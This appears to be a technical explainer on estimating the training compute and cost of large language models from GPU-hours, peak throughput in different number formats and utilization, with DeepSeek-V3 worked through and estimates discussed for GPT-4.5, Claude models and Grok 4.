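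Frontier developers may also get a larger speedup than these tests show, because they can write software for one model and cluster, as Hu did. The networks of very large clusters have the opposite effect. The tests with 256 GPUs already include a good deal of communication, but a frontier run can use a hundred times as many GPUs. Interruptions and uneven loads on the experts affect s less than utilization, since they slow training in both formats.

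Speed-up values for FP4 are the least certain, because the only direct comparison with BF16 used an 8-billion-parameter dense model. Even so, a poor guess at s is better than applying the borrowed utilization to the FP4 peak. If the true speed-up on a GB300 is 2.5 and the estimator assumes 1.5, the compute estimate is 40% too low. Using the FP4 peak with the borrowed utilization would make it 2.4 times the true value.

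## Checking against parameters and tokens, with DeepSeek-V3 worked through

When a developer publishes a model's active parameters, training tokens and GPU-hours, an estimator can calculate training compute from the parameters and tokens, then compare it with the estimate from GPU-hours. The two totals should agree, and using the wrong peak speed in the GPU-hours estimate creates a gap between them. DeepSeek-V3 is the best-documented FP8 run for this check because DeepSeek has published the model's architecture, token count, GPU-hours, training speed and utilization.

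### The operation count

DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule of six FLOP per parameter per token gives

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Zhao and colleagues, who work at DeepSeek, report that training DeepSeek-V3 takes 250 billion FLOP per token for sequences of 4,096 tokens. Over 14.8 trillion tokens, this comes to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 13% more than the estimate based on 6 FLOP per active parameter per token.

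Attention, which the simple rule leaves out, accounts for nearly all of the difference. *How Efficient Is DeepSeek V3?*, by Baobao Algorithm Notes, lists the dimensions needed to calculate it. The model has 61 layers, each with 128 attention heads (units that compare tokens in parallel). For each pair of tokens, a head does 192 multiply-adds to compare them and 128 more to combine the results. A token in a 4,096-token sequence has about 2,048 tokens before it on average, so attention in one layer takes 2 × 2,048 × 128 × (192 + 128), or 168 million FLOP per token, in the forward pass. Multiplying by 61 layers, and by three to include the backward pass, gives 30.7 billion FLOP per token.

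The remaining operations come from the parameters. *An infra-oriented diagram of the DeepSeek-V3 architecture*, a guide from 2026, gives the exact number of active parameters as 36,625,618,432. This count includes the output head, which has about 0.93 billion parameters, but excludes the input embedding.

| Part of the model | Format | Billion FLOP per token | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layers, with gating | Almost all FP8 | 214.2 | 85.5% |
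| Attention operators | BF16 | 30.7 | 12.3% |
| Output head | BF16 | 5.6 | 2.2% |
| Total | | 250.5 | |

The total matches DeepSeek's figure of 250 billion. Attention's 12% share is unusually large. It is about 2% in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, partly because Reflection's model computes attention only between tokens in the same document.

A common shortcut for attention would have missed much of this. The Kempner Institute's training software estimates attention as 12 × layers × model width × sequence length, which gives 21.5 billion FLOP per token for DeepSeek-V3. That formula counts every pair of tokens, including pairs the model doesn't need. The correct figure for the same pairs is 61.4 billion. The shortcut assumes that the heads' combined width equals the model's width, but in DeepSeek-V3 the combined width is much larger.

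DeepSeek's figure also seems to omit the compute for an extra module that predicts the token after the next one during training. The 37 billion active parameters don't include this module, which has one more layer and uses the output head a second time. By the same arithmetic, it adds about 10 billion FLOP per token, or 4%, which would raise the total to roughly 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The estimates below also leave it out.

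### The hardware-based estimate

DeepSeek reports 2.664 million H800-hours for pretraining. Zhao and colleagues give a utilization of 38.94% and state that they divided by the BF16 peak. They also identify the chips as the SXM version of the H800, whose BF16 peak is 989 TFLOP/s. The hardware formula then gives

(2.664 × 10⁶ × 3,600) × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.3894 = 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This agrees with the operation count. The training speed also gives the same number, without using a peak FLOP/s figure. On 2,048 GPUs, DeepSeek processed 272.8 billion tokens a day, or about 1,542 tokens per second on each GPU. At 250 billion FLOP per token, each GPU achieved 385 TFLOP/s, the same speed Zhao and colleagues report.

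Suppose a reader knows that DeepSeek trained in FP8 and applies the 38.94% to the FP8 peak of 1,979 TFLOP/s. The estimate doubles to 7.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To use that many operations, DeepSeek would have needed to train on about 30 trillion tokens, or use a model with about 78 billion active parameters.

Epoch AI's method notes call a hardware-based estimate unambiguous when the developer has reported the chip model, the number of chips, the training time, the number format and the utilization. DeepSeek-V3 meets all five conditions, yet a reader could still get its training compute wrong by a factor of two. The list should also include the peak throughput that the developer used to calculate utilization.

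The close agreement between the two methods is partly circular. DeepSeek calculated the 38.94% from its own count of operations per token, so multiplying by the same peak recovers that count. The GPU-hours may not be a separate measurement either. DeepSeek's technical report gives a rounded rate of 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, which for 14.8 trillion tokens comes to exactly 2.664 million GPU-hours. If DeepSeek calculated the total this way, the total would leave out any time lost to interruptions, although the company says it never had to roll the run back. The comparison confirms which peak the percentage is based on, but it can't confirm the token count or the hours.

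NVIDIA's test of the same model provides some outside support for DeepSeek's figure of 385 TFLOP/s per GPU. NVIDIA's Megatron Core software reached 368 TFLOP/s per GPU in FP8 on 1,024 H100s (see the section on speed-ups), while the FP8-peak reading would require 771.

The GPU-hours also need to cover the same stages as the tokens. DeepSeek used another 119,000 GPU-hours to extend the length of text the model can handle and 5,000 for post-training (the later training that shapes its answers). If the chips ran at the same speed throughout, these stages add about 5% and bring the total to 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, needed further training. Epoch AI estimated that its first stage of reinforcement learning (training on the model's own attempts at problems) took 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP, but warned that the figure could be double the true value because it had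 to guess the batch size.

### Causal and non-causal utilization

Zhao and colleagues report two utilization figures for the same run, 38.94% and 43.73%, which differ only in how attention operations are counted.

A language model predicts each token from the ones before it. In a grid of comparisons between tokens, with a row and a column for each token, the model therefore needs only the half below the diagonal. "Causal" utilization counts that half, and "non-causal" utilization counts the whole grid. Efficient attention software skips most of the unneeded half, so the causal figure is closer to the work the chips did. According to Zhao and colleagues, some training software, including Megatron, still reports the non-causal figure. If NVIDIA's 368 TFLOP/s follows that convention, the fair comparison is with DeepSeek's non-causal speed of 432 TFLOP/s.

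Using a utilization of 43.73% in the hardware formula gives 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 12% above the causal estimate. The attention formulas in Epoch AI's method notes also count the whole grid, so applying them to DeepSeek-V3 gives the higher number. Either convention works as long as the operation count and the utilization both follow it.

### The run's blended peak

The gap between the two conventions also shows how much of the arithmetic was attention. The non-causal speed is 432 TFLOP/s and the causal speed is 385, so the unneeded half of the attention grid accounts for 47 TFLOP/s. The needed half is the same size, so attention makes up 47 ÷ 385, or 12%, of the operations in the causal count, which matches the calculation from the model's dimensions.

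DeepSeek kept attention and the output head out of FP8. Together they account for 14.5% of the operations, which leaves 85.5% in FP8, and adding the times for the two parts gives

1 ÷ (0.855/1,979 + 0.145/989) ≈ 1,730 TFLOP/s

This is 1.75 times the BF16 peak. Measured against it, the run reached 22% utilization, compared with 19.5% against the full FP8 peak.

The calculation assumes that attention and the output head ran entirely in BF16. If DeepSeek used FP32 for some of that arithmetic, the blended peak would be lower. The calculation also ignores gating, which is less than 0.3% of the operations, and assumes 4,096-token sequences throughout pretraining.

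Idle time and communication help explain the low utilization of 22%. In the timings that Zhao and colleagues published, each training step took 19.9 seconds, and the chips spent about 2.1 of those idle, waiting for work from other stages of the pipeline. Communication was an even bigger obstacle. Epoch AI estimated that sending tokens to their experts in the forward pass alone would take more than 11 days if all the data went over the network between servers and no arithmetic ran at the same time. That estimate assumed 16-bit values, but DeepSeek sent them in FP8, so about half that time is more realistic. The other transfers would take several times as long again, and the full run lasted only 54 days, so DeepSeek had to overlap most of this communication with arithmetic.

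### What outsiders estimated

DeepSeek published its GPU-hours in December 2024 and its utilization in May 2025. Between those dates, outsiders had to make their own assumptions about peak throughput.

In December 2024, a forum commenter estimated about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP by taking the H800's dense FP8 speed to be 1,400 TFLOP/s and assuming 40% utilization over 2.8 million GPU-hours. Before rounding, this gives 5.6 × 10²⁴, about 1.5 times DeepSeek's count for pretraining. Most of the excess comes from the assumed utilization, since 385 TFLOP/s is only 27.5% of 1,400. The assumed peak was too low, which made the overestimate smaller. With the correct FP8 peak of 1,979 TFLOP/s, the same method would have given 8.0 × 10²⁴.

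Had the commenter used the BF16 peak with the same 40% utilization and only the pretraining hours, they would have got 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, within 3% of DeepSeek's count. Multiplying by the 1.2 speed-up suggested earlier for mixture-of-experts models would have raised the estimate to 4.6 × 10²⁴, 23% too high. If FP8 did make this run 1.2 times as fast, the same model would have reached only about 32% utilization in BF16, so the borrowed 40% was already too high before the speed-up was applied.

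In January 2025, Epoch AI instead estimated DeepSeek-V3's training compute from parameters and tokens, which doesn't require a peak speed. Its total of about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP is slightly low because it omits attention. Epoch AI then inferred utilization from this total and the GPU-hours. It got 23% by assuming that the chips were PCIe boards with an FP8 peak of 1,500 TFLOP/s. Using the SXM board's peak lowers that to 17%, and including attention raises it to 19.5%.

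Epoch AI was responding to suspicions that DeepSeek had understated its training cost. It argued that the reported hours were, if anything, high for a model of this design, since the chips ran so inefficiently. Using the correct board in the calculation strengthens that argument, because the same hours then represent even more computing capacity.

Ceramic, a company that promotes its own training software, also estimated 23%. It too started from the PCIe board, using a BF16 speed of 755 TFLOP/s, so the match with Epoch AI's figure is weak evidence that either estimate is right.

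The closest early estimate came from a short public script, *DPSKV3MFU* (feifeibear, 2025). On 5 January 2025, four months before DeepSeek published 38.94%, the script put utilization at about 39.0% for sequences of 4,096 tokens. It divides by the H100's BF16 peak of 989.5 TFLOP/s, according to Baobao Algorithm Notes, which explains the method. Baobao Algorithm Notes changed some unit conversions and preferred the resulting 36.2%, treating 39.0% as an upper bound.

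Stratechery, a technology newsletter, argued that 2.8 million GPU-hours were enough to train the model. Its calculation used 333.3 billion FLOP per token, without explaining the figure, and a total capacity of 3.97 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for the 2,048 GPUs. The FLOP per token is a third higher than DeepSeek's later figure, the same excess that repeating the full forward pass would cause. The capacity is within about 2% of the correct FP8 peak. Together they imply a total of 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and a utilization of 25%, so Stratechery's conclusion still holds.

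| Estimate | Peak per GPU (TFLOP/s) | Utilization | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum comment, December 2024 | 1,400, as FP8 | 40%, assumed | 5.6 × 10²⁴ |
| feifeibear, January 2025 | 989.5, BF16 | 39.0%, calculated | 3.7 × 10²⁴, implied |
| Epoch AI, January 2025 | 1,500, FP8 on a PCIe board | 23%, calculated | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Stratechery, January 2025 | 1,940, FP8 | 25%, implied | 4.9 × 10²⁴, implied |
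| Zhao and colleagues, May 2025 | 989, BF16 | 38.94%, reported | 3.7 × 10²⁴, implied |

The paper by Zhao and colleagues settled which board DeepSeek used, which peak it divided by and how many operations each token took. An outsider could have worked out the board earlier, because DeepSeek's technical report described the H800 as having 132 processing blocks, the full number for an H100 SXM. The Next Platform's *How Did DeepSeek Train Its AI Model On A Lot Less* later presumed, in January 2025, that the chips were SXM boards, and noted that the PCIe version has some of its cores switched off.

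### The implied-utilization test

The DeepSeek-V3 comparison can be turned into a test for other runs:

1. Count the operations from active parameters and tokens, adding attention if the architecture is known.
2. Divide by the GPU time in seconds to get the speed each GPU achieved.
3. Divide that speed by every peak that might apply.
4. Compare the results with the utilization the developer published. If there isn't one, compare them with similar runs.

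For DeepSeek-V3, 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP over 9.59 billion GPU-seconds is 386 TFLOP/s.

| Candidate peak | TFLOP/s | Implied utilization |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 on the ordinary CUDA cores | 133.8 | 288% |
| BF16, PCIe board | 756 | 51.0% |
| BF16, SXM board | 989 | 39.0% |
| FP8, PCIe board | 1,513 | 25.5% |
| FP8, SXM board | 1,979 | 19.5% |
| FP8 with sparsity, SXM board | 3,958 | 9.7% |

Only the BF16 peak of the SXM board fits the published 38.94%. The next closest candidate is 12 percentage points away, so the same peak would still fit best if the operation count were off by 10%.

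Without a published utilization, the test is much weaker. It rules out the CUDA-core peak, because no chip can exceed its peak, and casts doubt on the sparse FP8 peak. The other four values are all plausible for some kind of run. Epoch AI's typical range of 30–50% would favour the two BF16 peaks, even though DeepSeek trained in FP8. An implied utilization can show which peak a developer divided by, but a plausible percentage doesn't identify the number format.

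Other runs by the same developer can narrow the range. Volcengine's *DeepSeek 开源周(二)*, a Chinese overview of DeepSeek's models, gives the H800-hours per trillion tokens for two earlier models: 300,600 for DeepSeek 67B, a dense model, and 172,800 for DeepSeek-V2, a mixture-of-experts model with 21 billion active parameters. Zhao and colleagues put DeepSeek-V2's compute at 155 billion FLOP per token. For DeepSeek 67B, the six-FLOP rule gives 402 billion.

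| Model | Type | TFLOP/s per GPU | Share of BF16 peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 67B | Dense | 371 | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | Mixture of experts | 249 | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Mixture of experts, FP8 | 386 | 39% |

The shares assume that all three models ran on SXM boards. DeepSeek-V2 probably didn't train in FP8, since Zhao and colleagues say that no large open-source model had done so before DeepSeek-V3. Speed per GPU rose by a factor of 1.55 from DeepSeek-V2 to DeepSeek-V3, which FP8 and better software could together explain. If the 38.94% were a share of the FP8 peak, the speed would have tripled in the seven months between the two releases. FP8 can account for a factor of two at most, so the rest would have had to come from better software.

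Baobao Algorithm Notes puts DeepSeek-V2 at about 21% rather than 25%. The six-FLOP rule without attention gives almost the same figure, 20.5%. Attention accounts for about a fifth of DeepSeek-V2's compute, so leaving it out makes the improvement in DeepSeek-V3 look larger than it was.

The test can also catch mistakes in documentation. The Kempner Institute's software divides by the BF16 peak unless the user overrides it. This overstates the utilization of an FP8 run by a factor of about two, because dividing by a smaller peak gives a larger percentage, but the documentation says the utilization is understated by that factor. A user who followed the documentation and doubled a logged 39% would arrive at 78% of the FP8 peak, or 1,540 TFLOP/s on an H100. Calculating the speed from the operation count would give the true figure, which is a quarter of that.

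### What the size of a gap suggests

When the two methods disagree, the ratio between their results often suggests the cause. The table gives the hardware-based estimate divided by the operation count. Most of these errors can also occur in reverse, which inverts the ratio.

| Ratio | Likely causes | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 1.15 | Attention left out or counted over the whole grid; later training stages included in the GPU-hours | Counting rules and stages covered |
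| About 1.3 | Full recomputation of the forward pass; SXM peak used for a PCIe board | Source of the utilization figure; exact board |
| 1.2 to 1.7 | Steady-state utilization applied to hours that include restarts | Average utilization over the whole run |
| About 2 | FP8 peak paired with BF16 utilization; peak with sparsity; multiply-adds counted as one FLOP; each GPU counted as two | Divisor, datasheet footnotes, profiler, chip count |
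| About 4 or 6 | FP4 peak paired with BF16 utilization | Divisor |
| Much larger | Extra forward passes; wrong inputs | Training method; active or total parameters |

Repeating the whole forward pass adds two FLOP per parameter to the usual six, so the chip does 1.33 times as many operations. This causes a gap only if the utilization or speed includes the repeated operations, as figures from hardware counters do. DeepSeek repeated only some steps, which The Next Platform lists as the normalization and the "up-projections" in attention, which expand compressed values to full size. Repeating the up-projections adds a little under 3% to the operation count, calculated from the model's dimensions.

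Using the specifications for the wrong board causes a gap of 1.31, which is too close to the gap from full recomputation to tell the two apart by size. The number of processing blocks or the memory bandwidth can show whether the board is wrong.

A factor of two has the most possible explanations, and two of them can produce the same number. *How fast can an LLM go?*, an online guide to model speed, describes the annoyance of having to keep halving NVIDIA's datasheet speeds to remove sparsity. The H100 SXM's BF16 speed with sparsity is 1,979 TFLOP/s, the same as its dense FP8 speed. An estimator who finds 1,979 in someone else's calculation therefore can't tell which mistake led to it. In either case, if utilization was measured against the dense BF16 peak, the correct figure is 989 TFLOP/s.

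A gap well above a factor of two usually means that one method omits part of the work or uses a wrong input. In distillation, for example, a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger teacher model. If the teacher has ten times as many active parameters and runs on every token, its forward passes add 20 FLOP per token for each parameter of the smaller model. The chips then do 26 FLOP per parameter instead of six, more than four times the simple count. A wrong input can cause an even larger gap. Using DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion total parameters instead of its 37 billion active ones would overstate its operation count by a factor of 18, and the hardware-based estimate would look far too low.

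### Where the test fails

Two errors can cancel and leave a correct total. Suppose DeepSeek's profiler had counted each multiply-add as one FLOP and reported 19.5% of the BF16 peak. A reader who wrongly paired that figure with the FP8 peak would get the correct total, 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and have no reason to look for either mistake. In the forum comment, a peak that was too low partly offset a utilization that was too high. Agreement between the totals is more convincing when each input also matches its source.

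Poor efficiency can also mislead estimators who have no operation count, by making a wrong estimate look more plausible than the right one. Reflection's Beam run reached 21% of the BF16 peak. Using the FP8 peak by mistake would double the compute estimate and imply a BF16 utilization of 42%, in the middle of the typical range.

The test also can't detect a false input that both methods share. If a developer overstated its training tokens and calculated its utilization from them, the operation count and the hardware-based estimate would rise together and still agree. Detecting that would require separate evidence of the training speed, such as hardware counters or rerunning part of the training on the same chips.

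## Estimates when the developer does not disclose the format

Developers of most leading models publish neither the architecture nor the number format, so outsiders can't count the operations or look up one correct peak speed. *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) found that no developer of a leading model had reported its training compute, and that almost none of the leading models from the past year had even an outside estimate. An estimator who has some idea of the number of chips and the length of the run can still use the hardware formula by calculating the total for each possible format and weighting the results.

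### Weighting the possible formats

The method has four steps:

1. List the formats that the chip supports and that developers were using at the time.
2. Give each format a probability.
3. Pair each format with a speed that a run in that format would plausibly reach.
4. Calculate the training compute for each case, then report a central value and a range.

Suppose a developer used 100,000 H100s for 90 days, or 7.8 × 10¹¹ GPU-seconds. The H100 has no peak throughput for FP4, so the candidate formats are BF16 and FP8.

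| Assumption | TFLOP/s per GPU | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| BF16, at 40% of the BF16 peak | 396 | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |
| FP8, 1.2 times as fast as BF16 | 475 | 3.7 × 10²⁶ |
| FP8, 1.4 times as fast as BF16 | 554 | 4.3 × 10²⁶ |
| FP8, at 40% of the FP8 peak | 792 | 6.2 × 10²⁶ |

The last row assumes that FP8 doubled the training speed, which is unlikely given the measurements in the section on speed-ups. A speed-up of 1.2 suits mixture-of-experts models, and 1.4 is the low end of the range for large dense models on H100s. The rest of this example uses 1.4.

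These errors multiply, so a geometric mean is a sensible central value. If p is the probability that the run used FP8, the central value is 3.1 × 10²⁶ × 1.4ᵖ. This gives 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP at even odds, 3.3 × 10²⁶ if p is 20%, and 4.0 × 10²⁶ if p is 80%, so a rough probability is enough.

The range should also allow for different utilization rates. A BF16 run at 30% of the BF16 peak would give 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An FP8 run on chips that would have reached 50% of the BF16 peak in BF16 would give 5.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The estimator can therefore report 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with a range of 2.3 to 5.4 × 10²⁶.

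On newer chips, the possible formats also include FP4. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab has published a post titled *End‑to‑End 4‑Bit Training*. If an estimator moves 10% of the probability from BF16 to FP4 and assumes a speed-up of 2.5, the central value rises by about 10%, but the top of the range can rise much more.

### GPT-4.5 and "FP8 FLOPs"

One forum estimate for GPT-4.5, a language model that OpenAI released in early 2025, assumes 100,000 H100s running for three months at 40% utilization. It gives about 3 × 10²⁶ "BF16 FLOPs" or 6 × 10²⁶ "FP8 FLOPs".

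The two figures are totals for different possible runs, not the same total in different units, since an operation counts as one FLOP in either format. The lower figure is the number of operations the chips could have done in BF16 at 40% of that format's peak, and the higher figure is the equivalent for FP8. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 only once, so at most one figure can be right. If FP8 made training 1.4 times as fast, the actual total lies between them.

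The assumed format also affects guesses about the model's size. The forum commenter assumed that training on 120 tokens per active parameter was the most efficient use of compute. For P active parameters, the six-FLOP rule then becomes C = 720 × P², so 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP implies about 660 billion active parameters and 6.2 × 10²⁶ implies about 930 billion. The commenter used 5 × 10²⁶, which gives about 830 billion.

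*Hidden messages from OpenAI GPT 4.5 announcement*, a blog post, points to a remark about low-precision training in OpenAI's launch video. The remark is some evidence that OpenAI used low precision, and could justify raising the probability of FP8 to perhaps 80%. It doesn't establish how much of the arithmetic used a shorter format, or how much that sped up the run.

The number of chips and the training time are less certain than the format. Epoch AI estimated a cluster of 40,000–100,000 H100s and a duration of 90–165 days (10th to 90th percentiles). Multiplying the geometric midpoints of these ranges gives 185 million H100-hours. If the two inputs vary independently, the 10th and 90th percentiles for GPU time are about 110 and 320 million hours, which differ by a factor of three. At 40% of the BF16 peak, 185 million hours gives 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and an FP8 speed-up of 1.4 would raise this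 to 3.7 × 10²⁶.

Epoch AI also has a much lower estimate, 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which it inferred from GPT-4.5's benchmark scores. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known training compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average and sometimes by as much as 5. The hardware and benchmark estimates differ by at least a factor of four, so knowing the format would still leave most of the disagreement unexplained.

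### Estimates for Claude models in 2026

In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train and that outsiders generally overestimate the figure, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

Vladimir Nesov responded in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, by revising an earlier guess for the Claude Opus 4 series. The earlier guess was 3 × 10²⁶ "FP8 FLOPs", from about 50,000 H100s. The new one is about a quarter of that, from about 25,000 H100s training in BF16. Nesov also changed the assumed design:

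| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Format | FP8 | BF16 |
| H100s | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Six-FLOP rule | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 7.3 × 10²⁵ |

Halving the number of chips and changing the format each account for a factor of two in the fourfold drop. But the format accounts for that much only if FP8 would have doubled the speed. With a speed-up of 1.4, the original 50,000 H100s would have done about 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in FP8 and 1.5 × 10²⁶ in BF16. McCandlish's statement is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic trained in BF16, since fewer chips, a shorter run or lower utilization could also explain a total below 10²⁶.

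Nesov described the kind of FLOP in Anthropic's figure as undetermined. If Anthropic counted operations, outsiders can compare the figure directly with a count from parameters and tokens, without knowing the format.

Format labels will matter more on newer chips. Nesov lowered a guess for a model that Anthropic might train in 2027 from 6 × 10²⁷ "FP8 FLOPs" to 1.5 × 10²⁷ "BF16 FLOPs". The FP8 peak of NVIDIA's Rubin chip is 4.4 times its BF16 peak, so an estimator who kept the same chips, hours and utilization could get a drop of about this size just by changing the assumed format.

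### Claude 3.5 Sonnet's compute from its cost

For some models, the only public clue is the price. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, cost "a few $10M's" to train. Dividing the cost by the price of a GPU-hour gives the GPU time, and the hardware formula does the rest. A forum estimate used this method to get a range of 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, with these inputs:

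| Input | Low case | High case | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cost | $40 million | $80 million | × 2 |
| Price per H100-hour | $4 | $2 | × 2 |
| Utilization | 30% | 50% | × 1.67 |
| Peak speed | BF16 | FP8 | × 2 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | × 13.3 |

Uncertainty about the format accounts for a factor of two, or about a quarter of the range on a logarithmic scale. If both cases used BF16, the range would be 1.1 to 7.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Cost and price together account for a factor of four, so a better figure for either would help as much as knowing the format.

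The high case also assumes too high a throughput. It uses half of the H100's FP8 peak, or 989 TFLOP/s, while NVIDIA's own tuned benchmark for Llama 3.1 405B reached 822 TFLOP/s. Assuming that FP8 speeds up training by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2 lowers the top of the range to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The format then accounts for a factor of 1.4 in the 9.3-fold range.

Epoch AI estimated a very similar range, 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for the later Claude 3.7 Sonnet, after Anthropic suggested that this model had also cost a few tens of millions of dollars. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Epoch AI estimated 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP from benchmark scores, close to the forum estimate's central value of 4 × 10²⁵.

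### Grok 4

Cost and energy estimates that start from GPU-hours don't depend on whether the model was trained in FP8 or another number format. Epoch AI estimated that xAI used 246 million H100-hours to train Grok 4. At $1.90–2.20 per hour, the cost comes to about $490 million. Epoch AI also estimated that training used 310 GWh of energy, starting from the H100's maximum power of 700 watts and adjusting for average load, other hardware and cooling.

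Training compute depends on the format. Epoch AI estimates it at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP over 246 million GPU-hours, or 565 TFLOP/s per GPU. That is 57% of the BF16 peak or 29% of the FP8 peak. The BF16 figure is above the typical range of 30–50%, while the FP8 figure is ordinary for that format, which might suggest that xAI used FP8. But Epoch AI based both the FLOP and the GPU-hours largely on xAI's public statements, which it calls vague, and an error in either could also explain the high BF16 figure.

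Reinforcement learning adds more uncertainty than the format does. The model generates long answers during this stage, which leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. xAI's launch presentation suggested that Grok 4 had as much reinforcement learning as pretraining, possibly measured in GPU time. If half the GPU hours ran at 40% of the BF16 peak and half at 10%, the total would be 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than half of Epoch AI's estimate.

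### Converting FLOP back into dollars

An estimator who knows the operation count can run the hardware formula in reverse to find the cost:

cost = C ÷ (H × U × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

The peak speed H is now in the denominator, so the error is in the opposite direction. If the assumed peak is too high, the estimated cost of the run is too low.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used this formula for Epoch AI to study two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. They assumed H800s at the BF16 peak of 989 TFLOP/s, or at 1,513 TFLOP/s if the developer had stated that it trained in FP8. Only MiniMax-M2 in their sample met that condition. They assumed utilization of 15–35% for pretraining and a price of $1.50–3.00 per GPU-hour.

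We can test the method on DeepSeek-V3 because DeepSeek published the true GPU-hours. The table starts from 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and uses 25% utilization and $2 per hour.

| Peak speed used | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| BF16, 989 TFLOP/s | 4.2 million | $8.3 million |
| FP8, 1,513 TFLOP/s | 2.7 million | $5.4 million |
| FP8, 1,979 TFLOP/s | 2.1 million | $4.2 million |
| None (reported hours) | 2.66 million | $5.3 million |

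The closest result uses a peak speed for the wrong board. Denain and Wu's BF16 figure is for the SXM version of the H800, but their FP8 figure is for the slower PCIe version, so their FP8 peak is 1.53 times their BF16 peak instead of twice as high. That ratio happens to be closer to the speed-ups developers get in practice, so if the same utilization is used for both formats, the error is smaller than it would be with the correct FP8 peak.

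If a developer trained in FP8 without disclosing it, an estimate based on the BF16 peak overstates the cost by a factor equal to the realized speed-up. Denain and Wu found that final training runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's spending on research and development compute and 12.3% of Z.ai's. If all of these runs had used FP8 but had been estimated as BF16 runs, correcting for a speed-up of 1.4 would lower those shares to about 16% and 9%. This would strengthen their conclusion that final training runs are a minority of the spending.

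Converting GPU-hours to FLOP and then FLOP to dollars can introduce an error if the two steps assume different formats, even when neither step is wrong by itself. If one estimator uses the BF16 peak for the first step and another uses the FP8 peak for the second, at the same utilization, the estimated cost is half the true figure. Calculating the cost directly from GPU-hours avoids this error. Epoch AI did so for GPT-4.5, saying it had better evidence about the cluster and the duration than about the FLOP.

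### When a factor of two matters

For a single model, an undisclosed format is often a minor source of error. An error of a factor of two fits inside even the narrowest of Epoch AI's 90% confidence bands, which allows a factor of three either way, and hardly matters in the widest, which allows a factor of 31. If the other inputs already fill the narrowest band, an independent format error of up to a factor of two widens it from 3 to about 3.7, and an error of up to 1.4 widens it to about 3.2.

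Rankings are more sensitive to assumptions about format and utilization. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok-3. GPT-4.5 would rank below Grok-3 using the forum's BF16 figure and above it using the FP8 figure. xAI's later model, Grok 4, is close enough to Grok-3, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, that a small change in assumed utilization could reverse their order.

Other rankings can hold even if the assumed format is wrong. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI argues that new training methods let OpenAI reach GPT-4.5's performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. If the real gap between the two models was anywhere near tenfold, a factor-of-two format error wouldn't close it. But OpenAI also wanted GPT-5 to outperform GPT-4.5, so it may have used more compute than that comparison suggests.

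The format can also determine whether a model's estimated compute exceeds a threshold. A 90-day run on 30,000 H100s uses 9.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% of the BF16 peak, or 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP if FP8 made training 1.4 times as fast. Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027. Such a count can change if many models have estimates just below the threshold but were trained in FP8.

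A consistent error doesn't affect growth rates, because it cancels when one year's estimate is divided by another's. Estimated growth rates become wrong when developers change format but estimators keep assuming the old one. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Suppose the true growth is fivefold a year for three years, during which developers move from BF16 to FP8, with a speed-up of 1.4.

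| How the estimator treats the later runs | Apparent growth per year |
|---|---|
| BF16 peak, BF16 utilization | 4.5 times |
| Correct speed | 5.0 times |
| FP8 peak, BF16 utilization | 5.6 times |

Both errors leave the apparent growth rate within Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval of four- to sixfold a year. If the same one-off error were spread over six years instead of three, the apparent growth would be 4.7 or 5.3 times a year. An error of a factor of 1.4 shifts a forecast of when a model will reach a given amount of compute by about two and a half months.

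Comparisons between training runs and data centres can also mix peak speeds for different precisions. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, used 16-bit speeds throughout to match how OpenAI trained GPT-4. This keeps the comparison consistent, but a developer who trained 1.4 times as fast with FP8 could complete 28 such runs a month instead of 20.

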